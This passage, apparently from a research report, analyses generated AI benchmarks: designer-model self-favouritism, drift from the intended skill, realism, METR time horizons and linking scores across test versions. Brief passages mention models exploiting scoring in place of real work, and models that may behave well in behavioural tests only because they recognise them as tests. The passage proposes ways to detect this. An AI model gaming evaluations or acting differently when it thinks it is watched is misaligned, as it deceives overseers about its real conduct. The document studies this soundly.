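5. **Publish ties.** On its leaderboards, Scale Labs gives each model a rank equal to one plus the number of models that are significantly better, so models that the test can't separate often share a rank. It counts a model as better only if the two 95% intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference directly, so some of the ties may hide real gaps.

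6. **Compare the ranking with trusted tests of the same ability.** *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied two checks to its rankings and excluded eight of 56 benchmarks. Four were saturated, and four failed a comparison with published results from HELM, a large collection of model evaluations. That comparison can reveal rankings that depend on following an output format instead of on ability. The correlation should not be the only evidence, because reversing the order of the best five of 20 models still leaves a rank correlation of 0.97. It is more informative to look at close pairs that both tests separate with confidence. If the tests disagree about such a pair, reading the two models' answers can help to show whether the new benchmark has found a real difference or has a fault.

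## Favouritism towards the designing model and drift from the intended skill

A generated benchmark can be hard and separate models clearly but still mislead. One risk is favouritism, where the test suits the model that wrote it. The other is drift, where the search makes items harder by testing something other than the intended skill.

### Telling favouritism from ability

A model that gets the highest score on its own test may be the best model, or the test may favour it. Either could explain Claude Sonnet 5's lead on the mathematics test it wrote through MetaBench-Harness. To tell the two explanations apart, at least two models must each write a test and take both tests. Suppose models A and B do this and get the following results.

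| Author of the test | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| B | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

Model A leads model B on both the test A wrote and the test B wrote, so A is probably the stronger model, but its lead is 10 points larger on its own test. If one test is harder for both models by the same amount, the leads don't change, so the extra 10 points are the sum of A's advantage on its own test and B's advantage on its own. These scores aren't enough to work out how much of the 10 points comes from each advantage. A third test of the same skill, written by a neutral author, could settle this by measuring A's lead when neither model has an advantage.

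Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, ran an experiment of this kind with seven models. They are the team behind BenchMaker, and they had each model use it to write tests of mathematics and language understanding. All seven models took all the tests, with the human-written MATH and MMLU-Pro as neutral comparisons. For each model they calculated

self-bias = (own accuracy ÷ group average, on its own test) − (own accuracy ÷ group average, on the human-written test)

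The average advantage was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the group averages 60%, these advantages equal about 6 and 3.5 points. The five best models on LiveBench were within 1.1 points of each other, so an advantage of this size could easily decide a close ranking.

Some of the measured bias may come from differences in test difficulty, which affect the ratio of accuracies. If a strong model scores 90% on a test where the typical model scores 80%, the ratio is 1.125. Under item response theory, the same difference in ability would give scores of 60% and 40% on a harder test, a ratio of 1.5. A strong model that wrote a harder test than MATH would therefore seem to favour itself even if it had no special advantage.

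### Shared knowledge, familiar phrasing and shared errors

A model could do well on its own test because the wording is familiar, because it chose topics it knows, or because it makes the same mistakes in the answer key and in its answers. Yuan and colleagues tested each explanation separately. To test wording, they had each model rephrase the human-written questions and left the answer keys unchanged. To test topics, they had each model write its own questions, which OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for people, then rephrased and answered. To test shared errors, they had each model write answer keys for the human-written questions.

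| What the model supplied | Self-bias in mathematics | Self-bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to more than the whole, so they aren't exact shares, but answer keys clearly matter most. Suppose a model writes wrong keys for 20 of 100 questions. If it repeats 12 of those mistakes when it takes the test, 12 wrong answers count as correct. Another model that makes 4 of the same mistakes gains 4 points. The model that wrote the key therefore has an 8-point advantage, even if the topics and wording favour neither model.

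This suggests that computing the answer keys with a program, or checking answers by running them, would remove much of the designing model's advantage. But the experiment may overstate the effect of the keys, since a model might make more mistakes on other people's questions than on its own.

Open-ended tasks such as translation have no answer key, so a model often judges the responses as well. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of judging it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which models know relatively poorly. All three translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text ranked the translations. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

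| Translator | Ranks on Gemini's test | Ranks on GPT-4.1's test | Ranks on Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on the other two tests, and its own test placed it 0.55 ranks higher than those two did on average. The difference was 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini. These figures are somewhat inflated, because a test that raises its designer's rank also lowers the ranks of the other models.

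The team then replaced the judges with MetricX, an independent program that scores translations. Claude's self-advantage fell to 0.09, so most of it had come from the judging. GPT-4.1's self-advantage fell only to 0.24, so most of it had come from the texts GPT-4.1 had written. Gemini's self-advantage fell by about half, to 0.12.

Repetitive writing seems to explain part of the advantage models have on texts they wrote. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than their rivals did. Compared with keeping 50 texts at random, keeping only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts reduced the advantage of Gemini and GPT-4.1 by a little under a fifth and removed Claude's, which was already small.

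Self-advantage was mostly smaller in languages that the models handle well. On chatbot prompts in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost none. Xu and colleagues describe the result as near zero overall, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high in both languages, much as it did in Bemba. The three models also ranked three weaker open models in the same order. Favouritism is therefore most likely to change a ranking when the models are close in quality, which is when people most need a new benchmark.

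Some measurements overstate how much judges favour their own answers. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it, and this looks like self-preference when the answer is its own. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected the baseline for this, measured self-preference fell by at least 59% in all eight comparisons on mathematics and MMLU questions, and became slightly negative in three.

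### Models from the same family

It is less clear whether a test also favours relatives of the model that wrote it. Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, had models from four families write 700 items each. In most items, the model must find something wrong in a passage, such as a sentence that doesn't belong. On the Claude-written test, Claude models scored 2 points higher on average than the others. On the other three tests, models from the same family as the test's writer scored 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than the rest. The team concludes that there is no family advantage.

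However, these figures are raw accuracies, so they reflect ability as well as any favouritism. Across all four tests, the Claude models averaged about 7 points less than the others, so their 2-point lead on the Claude-written test is a relative gain of about 9 points. The same adjustment gives the GPT models a relative loss of almost 10 points on the GPT-written test. Some of this variation may come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which averaged below 26% when most others scored above 50%. The results vary too much to show that the family effect is close to zero.

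*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a test of code completion, provides better evidence because its analysis adjusts for the ability of the tested models. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to write about 600 items each, and tested nine newer models. Their regression predicts whether a model passes an item, based on which model is tested, which family of models wrote the item, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the completion. An extra term for models tested on items written by their own family was small and not statistically significant.

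The nine models tested ranked similarly on the items written by each of three other models, with correlations of at least 0.91 between the rankings, though close models could still swap places. The three models that wrote the items were older than all the models tested, so the study can't show how well a model does on items it wrote itself.

Other checks mostly found little favouritism towards the designing model's family. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found none in questions meant to provoke biased answers, and *RoleConflictBench* (2025) got similar rankings when a different model generated its scenarios. But *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found bias in tests of search systems for which models had written the queries, the relevance labels or both.

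Model families may also become harder to define. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used only DeepSeek models to build its benchmark and expected a slight bias towards that family. One checking step helped DeepSeek-R1, but it also helped OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. The paper warns that bias gets harder to measure as developers train models on the outputs of other families.

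### Mixing designer models

Human-written benchmarks can also favour some models. People write about what they know, and their tests leak into training data. In the *Silencer* experiments, some models did relatively worse on the generated tests than on the human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues traced this to contamination, which had raised those models' scores on the human-written tests.

Using several models as designers can also reduce the advantage each has on its own test. In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues had the models pool their lists of topics, rephrase each other's questions and compare answers, which lowered the average self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining tests from several models then lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to tests that agreed with the combined result lowered it to 0.014. The whole procedure raised the correlation with MATH scores from 0.79 to 0.94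 and used about 30% more tokens.

Comparing models' answers helped less than one would expect, given how much wrong answer keys matter. On its own, it reduced self-bias in mathematics by only 0.010, less than rephrasing did. The model that wrote each question still chose the final key after seeing the other models' answers, and the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Mixing items from several models reduces favouritism mostly by dilution. If a model has an advantage of 0.10 on its own items and writes a third of the test, its advantage on the whole test is about 0.033. If it writes a seventh, the advantage is about 0.014. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three contributing models and 0.008 with seven. Every contributor may keep a small advantage over a model that wrote no items, so a developer whose model was left out could still object.

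Mixing designers also can't remove a bias that they all share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models prefer text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If all the designers had this preference, the combined test would have it too.

A more direct remedy is to leave each model's own items out of its score. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write 30 problems each and solve only those written by others. A statistical model then estimated ability and problem difficulty together, so that models which wrote hard problems didn't gain from not having to solve them. This design removes the direct self-advantage, but related models still solve each other's problems. GPT-5.4 also settled disputed answer keys while competing as a solver, and it finished first. It may well have been the best solver, but using a judge from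 outside the competition would have ruled out the possibility that its judging role helped it win.

Builders can also limit how much the designer model decides. *SOMA* (2026), a test of understanding first-person video, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash only to fill in fixed question templates, and takes the correct and wrong options from existing annotations by set rules. Gemini is also one of four models that try to answer the questions without seeing the video, and the builders remove any question that Gemini and at least one other model get right. This filter makes the test slightly harder for Gemini, which may offset some favouritism, but the two effects are not necessarily the same size.

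### How a search drifts

Construct validity can fail in two ways. A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, such as a competition mathematics test with only counting problems. It can also require something outside that ability, such as an elaborate answer format. A test can have both faults even if every answer in its key is correct.

A search that rewards failure can easily add demands unrelated to the intended skill. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of mathematics problems, and the designer model adds five rules about how to write the answer. If the model follows each rule 95% of the time, and its slips are independent, it follows all five only 77% of the time. Its score falls to about 70%, though the mathematics is no harder. If another model follows the rules more reliably, the change may even improve discrimination between the models, and the search's objective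 would not penalise it.

Distractors and bookkeeping can have the same effect. A distractor is irrelevant information that a model must ignore, and bookkeeping means keeping track of many cases or conditions without a mistake. Most of the mathematics tasks from MetaBench-Harness, for example, required counting by cases. Chen and colleagues found that the harness had raised difficulty in both mathematics and coding mainly by making the requirements for the answer stricter and combining constraints.

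The average number of solving techniques a mathematics task required rose from 3.67 to 4.73, but the number of distinct abilities hardly changed, from 3.30 to 3.40. Much of the new difficulty therefore seems to come from extra steps. That isn't necessarily a fault, since real work involves bookkeeping too. But a low score would then be evidence of trouble with long, constrained problems, and the test's name should make this clear. The programming task that turned into a search for a planted error should likewise have a name that reflects what it tests.

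Making a task subtler can also make it ambiguous. Yoa and colleagues illustrate their process with a passage about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In the easy version, a sentence about photosynthesis is obviously out of place. In the hard version, the odd sentence says that social conformity often influences decisions in groups. Because this is still psychology, a reader could reasonably think it belongs.

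A validator model is supposed to reject ambiguous items, and it did reject one that two of three strong models had failed. Two of its options fitted the passage only loosely, so either could have been the odd one out. But the validator's instructions for checking harder versions are to be lenient and accept minor imperfections, and in a test of subtle differences in meaning, a minor imperfection may change the right answer.

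### How well the safeguards work

One safeguard is to state the intended ability before the search begins and check each new item against it. ArenaBencher and MetaBench-Harness both do this with a judge model. Judging whether an item tests the right ability is harder than checking an answer, and in MetaBench-Harness the judge agreed with people on this question only 68% of the time. Two judges who each approved 70% of tasks at random would agree 58% of the time, so this is a weak check.

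Expert review seems more reliable, at least in the one case with detailed figures. For *DevBench*, two reviewers who didn't know which model had written each item assessed its usefulness, realism, difficulty and fit with its category. They agreed 91% of the time. Poor fit with the category accounted for 17% of the main reasons for rejection. The study doesn't compare model rankings before and after review, so it is hard to say how much the review improved the benchmark's validity.

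Kumarappan and colleagues also checked whether their six categories measure different things. If two categories test separate abilities, models that do well on one shouldn't always do well on the other. Scores for understanding the purpose of code correlated weakly with scores for using software libraries (0.16) but strongly with scores for continuing a pattern (0.74). Three underlying factors explained about 87% of the variation, so the six category scores probably reflect two or three abilities.

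Comparing a benchmark with outside tests can show whether it measures roughly the intended skill. In Henniger and Poesia's *The Token Games* (2026), 18 models set programming puzzles for each other. Each puzzle is a short program, and a solution is any input that makes it return "true", so running the program shows whether a solution is correct. A model scores when it solves its own puzzle and its opponent can't. It loses the point if its own solution fails, which discourages impossible puzzles.

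The resulting ratings correlated with scores on Humanity's Last Exam (0.69), GPQA (0.77) and ARC-AGI (0.84), which is good evidence that the puzzles test some kind of general reasoning. But at the top of the ranking, GPT-5.4 finished 301 rating points ahead of GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 scored higher on four of the five outside benchmarks, including ARC-AGI (77.5% against 65.0%).

The difference comes mostly from how well the models write puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of its opponents' valid puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 97.6%, but GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its rounds as puzzle-setter and GPT-5.5 only 38.2%. The rating is useful for comparing how well models set problems, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of problem-solving, and the high correlations do not reveal this.

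### Realism and recognition of tests

Realism is part of validity because people usually want to know how a model will do outside the test. In *DevBench*, the designer models tended to write code that was too neat. Reviewers attributed 32% of rejections to "textbook-perfect" or oversimplified code, and another 23% to unrealistic handling of unusual cases. These problems occurred even though the models were instructed to avoid toy examples and the categories came from records of more than a billion real code completions. Real usage data can guide what a designer model writes about, but it doesn't ensure that the result looks realistic.

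Avoiding favouritism can also make a test less realistic. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests whether systems can find facts in documents built from templates, without a language model, so no model's style can influence the wording. The paper claims that failure on this test predicts failure on real documents, though success doesn't guarantee success on them. The claim about failure may be too strong, because a system could fail on an artificial layout and still read ordinary documents well.

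Realism matters even more when a test is about behaviour. A model still has to solve a mathematics problem that it recognises as a test, but it could behave well in a scenario about deception or misuse of data only because it recognises the test, and then behave differently in real use. A scenario that is too tidy, with one obvious temptation and no irrelevant detail, might be easy to recognise. Comparing designers from different model families wouldn't reveal the problem, since every model might recognise the same signs.

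Builders could test for this by mixing generated scenarios with records of real use and asking models to identify which are which. If models can tell them apart, builders could then compare how the models behave in scenarios they take to be real and in scenarios they take to be tests. Both sets need to offer similar opportunities to misbehave, or a difference in behaviour might come from the situations themselves. A stronger check would be to remove the details that reveal a scenario is a test and run it again, as long as the model still faces the same choice.

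## Whether regeneration keeps pace with model progress

Models keep improving while builders check a generated benchmark. Whether regeneration can keep up depends on how long each benchmark stays useful and how long its replacement takes to build and check.

### How fast models improve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though it may finish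 much faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In early 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour.

This progress also made the horizon harder to measure. In January 2026 METR doubled its stock of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but still had only 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for just 5 of these and estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

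When a model solves most of the long tasks, its limit is hard to estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Such estimates also depend more on how analysts fit the curve than estimates for weaker models do. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

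The rate of progress is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Tests of hacking ability seem to have become obsolete even faster. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios in July 2026 that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. His team considered those tests useless by late 2025, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Axios report. Slater's company sells AI-based security testing, so he has an interest in the claim.

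### How long a test stays useful

A simple calculation shows what a 3.6-month doubling time would do to a benchmark. Suppose a new test is set so that the best model scores 50%, and the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by one with every doubling of the time horizon. After k doublings the best model's score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k))

The table also shows how many items the test needs to measure the best model as precisely as 100 items did at the start, calculated with the information formula from item response theory. The last column gives the task length that would bring the score back to 50%.

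| Months since launch | Best model's score | Items for the same precision | Task length for a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 1× |
| 3.6 | 73% | 127 | 2× |
| 7.2 | 88% | 238 | 4× |
| 10.8 | 95% | 553 | 8× |

The test is still fairly informative after seven months but much less so after eleven. To keep the score at 50% after a year, the tasks must be about ten times as long (2^(12/3.6)).

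Builders can make a test last longer by designing it so that models score lower at the start. Under the same assumptions, a test takes 14.4 months to go from 12% to 88%, twice as long as one that starts at 50%.

The predicted score depends heavily on how much log-odds are assumed to rise per doubling. If they rose by only 0.6, the score after 10.8 months would be 86% instead of 95%. The rise per doubling probably isn't constant either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A generator that doubles the length of a two-minute task may barely change its difficulty.

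Progress also comes in jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at about 5.3 hours. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, then under the simple model it would score about 76% on a test where Opus 4.5 scored 50%. Across the interval that Cotra reports for that horizon, the score could be anywhere from 50% to 97%. A builder who regenerates a test on a fixed schedule could easily find that one release has used up most of the test's range.

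### Costs and build times

Most automated systems can produce a test in far less than seven months. The table's first three rows repeat costs and times from earlier sections, and the last two cover METR's largely human process.

| Work | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One BenchMaker question | $0.005 | not reported |
| One AutoBencher search, with tests of 17 models | about $60 | not reported |
| One BenchMeUp task from a real software project | $0.79 | 36 minutes |
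| Testing one model on METR's existing tasks | not reported | at least 1 to 2 weeks |
| Timing people on METR's tasks | not reported | several researcher-years |

Building BenchMeUp's 198 tasks one after another would take about five days and cost about $156. This includes the automated checks but not the authors' review.

Testing is slow even when the tasks already exist. METR runs a model six times on each task, or about 1,000 times in all. This takes a day in theory, but longer in practice because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people review runs in which the model may have exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

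The estimate for human timing comes from a reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* and covers two collections that supply most of METR's longer tasks. The person who replied also predicts that building and timing tasks will become exponentially harder. For example, if two people each attempt 50 tasks of 27 hours, they need 2,700 hours in total, or about 16 months of one person's full-time work. Tasks ten times as long would need 27,000 hours.

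Automated loops avoid the need to time people on tasks by setting difficulty from a model's score instead. However, a manager or safety researcher can get some idea of what a model can do from a 27-hour horizon, but not from a score of 50% on a test tuned to produce 50%.

### When a generator runs out of room

Regenerating a benchmark quickly doesn't help if the generator can't produce hard enough tasks. BeTaL's grid task, for example, allows at most 15 actions of each of four types, or 60 in total.

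If a model carries out each action correctly with probability q, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, its score on the longest items, which take 60 actions, is q⁶⁰. The table is based on the assumption that the model's error rate per action halves every 3.6 months.

| Months | Errors per action | Score with all 60 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 55% |
| 3.6 | 0.5% | 74% |
| 7.2 | 0.25% | 86% |
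| 10.8 | 0.125% | 93% |

The designer model might then propose 30 moves for each particle, but the program would cap this at 15. If the target were 50%, the search would return its hardest settings with a gap of 43 points. This failure is easy to notice because the gap stops shrinking. A larger board or a different mix of actions could add some difficulty that the calculation ignores, but both are bounded too.

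A programmer could raise the limit from 15 to 1,500 in a minute. Scores would fall again, but mostly because the benchmark would be testing whether a model can repeat the same steps without a mistake. METR excludes this kind of length from its measure, treating 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A model that can run code could also simulate any number of moves with a short program. Keeping the benchmark difficult for longer requires new kinds of action or new ways for actions to interact, and in BeTaL people have to write those.

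Systems that edit their own programs, such as MetaBench-Harness, have no fixed list of settings to exhaust, so their limit is harder to see. When the original type of task becomes too easy, the search can move to another type. MetaBench-Harness did this when it turned programming problems into tasks of finding a planted error.

### Long tasks and limited access

Testing the strongest models requires long tasks, and a search has to run those tasks many times. A standard error of 3 points requires 280 items per round, so ten rounds make 2,800 attempts. If each task takes a person 27 hours and an agent works five times as fast, the search uses about 15,000 hours of agent time. The agents can work in parallel within a round, so the search might still finish in a few days. But checking the attempts for exploited scoring would take a reviewer 467 hours, even at ten minutes each. Benchmark builders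 would have to use fewer items and accept more noise, or leave most of the review to another model.

Outside evaluators have little time to regenerate benchmarks before a release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to test it. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, three weeks earlier, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). A loop that needs feedback from the new model would have to finish within those ten days. Evaluators could instead use older models to prepare tests of increasing difficulty in advance, and hope that one of them suits the new model.

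### Designers that lag behind the models they test

Older models would then have to design tests for newer ones. This is feasible when the older model has information the newer one lacks, such as the solution it used to build a problem. It is harder when the older model has to select what is worth testing.

In its November work, METR tested this ability directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

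These results are consistent with BeTaL and BenchMeUp, whose designers fill in a plan or specification that people have written. They suggest that automation has gone further with the most labour-intensive parts of benchmark design than with choosing the question. AutoBenchmark's results also suggest this, since its agent designed a benchmark without human help and Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on it.

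Designer models improve along with the models they test, so the lag may not grow. If both improve at the same rate, a designer one generation behind today will still be one generation behind next year. The lag would shrink only if models improved faster at inventing tests than at passing them, and there is little evidence on whether they do.

### Generators as training environments

A program that produces unlimited problems and checks the answers is also a good training tool, because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can reward correct answers. Once a benchmark generator is public, a developer can train a model on 100,000 of its items. Fresh items would then offer little protection, because the model would already have practised that type of question.

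This may already affect which abilities improve fastest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found signs of acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that developers have explicitly targeted both fields and that answers in both are easy to check automatically. Generated benchmarks mostly cover the same fields because the answers are easy to check, so they could overstate general progress even if every item were sound.

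Keeping the generator private helps if the builders also limit how many items each developer sees. They could also reserve some kinds of item for testing and publish the rest. If a model did much better on the published kinds than on the reserved ones, and other models of similar ability did not, training on the generator would be a likely cause.

### Work without a computed answer

Regeneration is furthest behind on tasks with no answer that a program can compute, which make up much of what people want from AI systems. Choosing a research direction is an example, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models rate philosophical arguments and design evaluations, the models did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

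The gap between checkable tests and real work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is imperfect because the estimates come from a statistical conversion between two scales, and because staff know the background of their own work, which may make them faster than the contractors METR times. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate.

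Generators can use a judge model to score open-ended work, but then the test depends on the judge's preferences and ability. If the judge is weaker than the model being scored, the judge may reject answers because it can't follow them. Regenerating the benchmark more often wouldn't help, since each new version would have the same judge.

### Comparing scores across versions

Even when regeneration works perfectly, it can hide progress. Suppose a builder tunes version 1 of a test so that model A scores 50%, and later tunes version 2 so that model B scores 50%. The published scores are the same, although B may be far more capable. If the builder keeps resetting the test this way, the best model will score 50% every year and the scores will show no progress.

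To fix this, the builder could link the versions by reusing some items from version 1 or by also testing model A on version 2. Suppose model A scores 12% on version 2. The log-odds of 12% are about −2, so version 2 is two units harder than version 1, and model B is two units ahead of model A. In the simple model of progress above, that lead is two doublings, or 7.2 months.

Each link adds error. With 100 items in each version, the standard error of this one is

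√( 1/(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 1/(100 × 0.12 × 0.88) ) ≈ 0.37 units

After four such resets, the errors add up to about 0.73 units, or 2.6 months of progress. Using several models for each link would reduce the error. The method also assumes that both versions test the same ability. If version 2 has shifted from testing code writing to testing code auditing, the link will still produce a number, but it won't measure progress in either skill.

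METR's update shows how much changing the tasks can alter estimates for the same models, even when the old and new sets share most of their tasks. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the larger set. It left out some because they were no longer publicly available and others because they would have needed substantial changes to the testing software. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

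Comparing horizons from unlinked task sets can be badly misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and the best public models reached 27 hours in November. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate, because the first has a very wide interval and comes from a nearly saturated task set, while the second comes from new, harder tasks. Combining them would give only a little over one doubling in nine months, which would seem to contradict a doubling time of 3.6 months.

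The Epoch Capabilities Index links whole benchmarks instead of items. It applies item response theory to the scores of many models on many benchmarks, and estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and discrimination for each benchmark. The index can compare two models that have never taken the same test if a chain of other models and tests connects them. A newly generated benchmark can join the scale once several models already on the scale have taken it. Because the index estimates the new benchmark's difficulty separately, it doesn't matter that the builder tuned the test to 50%.

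A common scale lets researchers measure whether progress is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which estimates that Anthropic's models have gained capability about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (range 1.3 to 3 times). The estimate uses the Epoch index and could not have come from a series of separate tests, each reset to 50%.

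Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current scale can support claims of this kind. Saying that progress has doubled requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. According to Lewis, benchmark scores and the measures built from them lack this property. Fithian's finding supports the objection, since a tenfold increase in time horizon means different things at different lengths. The index is still useful for ranking models from different years, even if the distances between them are uncertain.

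### A theory of repeated rounds

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines whether repeated rounds of new items must eventually stop helping. It analyses a process in which people look for a model's mistakes and add them to a data set, and developers then fit a new model to the result. The paper measures success by how accurate the models become, so the benchmark serves as training data as well as a test.

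The process starts with a fixed population of examples, D, which represents everything the model should handle. Each round has the following steps.

1. Developers fit a model to the current data and get an error rate of at most ε on it.
2. Annotators find the examples in D that the model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these failures with the starting data and the failures from earlier rounds.

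If developers could fit the data perfectly, three rounds would be enough, because each new model would avoid all the earlier models' mistakes. No two models would then be wrong on the same example, so a majority vote of the three would always be right.

Three rounds still help a great deal when the error ε is small. If the starting data match the population and every part of a mixture has equal weight, the first model is wrong on at most a share ε of examples. The second model is fitted to a mixture in which the first model's failures make up half, so it is wrong on at most a share 2ε of those failures. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2ε² of all examples. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The majority vote fails only when at least two models are wrong together, so its error is at most 11ε², or 0.11% when ε is 1%.

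Further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds there are populations on which the error stays at around ε². This happens because a model can forget what was learned in earlier rounds. After 19 rounds of failures, for example, the mixture has 20 parts, each with a weight of 5%. If ε is 5%, a new model can get one whole part wrong and still meet its target. Progress also stalled after a few rounds in their simulations on two popular data sets.

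A more complicated design gets past this limit. Organisers run several of these processes, combine the resulting models, and use the combination to start another process. With two levels, the guaranteed error falls to around ε³.

The theory makes three strong assumptions: that annotators can find all of a model's failures, that some model in the class under study could get everything right, and that ε stays the same from round to round. The first is optimistic, which makes the negative result stronger. The last may be too pessimistic for language models, which also improve between rounds through more computing power and data from outside the benchmark. The proof also covers the worst case, and results on real populations may be better.

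A test can separate models well even if no model learns anything from it, so the result doesn't mean that a fourth generated test will fail to separate them. The forgetting still matters, because a benchmark that contains only the latest failures can't show whether a new model has lost an older skill. Keeping a sample of earlier items would guard against this, and the same items could link scores across versions.

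The theory also implies that when some labels are wrong, each round increases the share of mislabelled examples among the failures annotators collect, and the benchmark stops representing the population. The same concentration fills a hard generated test with broken answer keys.

Hardt has since written a book on benchmarks. He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

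### Competing ways to keep up

Developers of automated systems argue mainly that automation saves human work. Dsouza and colleagues point out that people still write and update dynamic benchmarks such as LiveBench, and that agent tasks add to the work because each one needs a carefully built environment. They also see automation as a way to reuse old benchmarks. Build times support their argument where a program can compute the answer and the generator can still make harder tasks, because a new version takes days to build and models take months to outgrow it. Their case is weaker for frontier models, since the target model in BeTaL's experiments was less capable than the models that designed the benchmarks.

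Supporters of expert-made tests can reply that experts decide what is worth measuring, and that timing people on the tasks, though slow, gives the scores a meaning. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks saturate less than others of similar age. But experts may not work fast enough. In March 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, thought her colleagues might struggle to create tasks that could still measure models at the end of the year. METR did produce harder tasks by November, so the approach has not failed yet, but the cost of timing people on them rises with every doubling.

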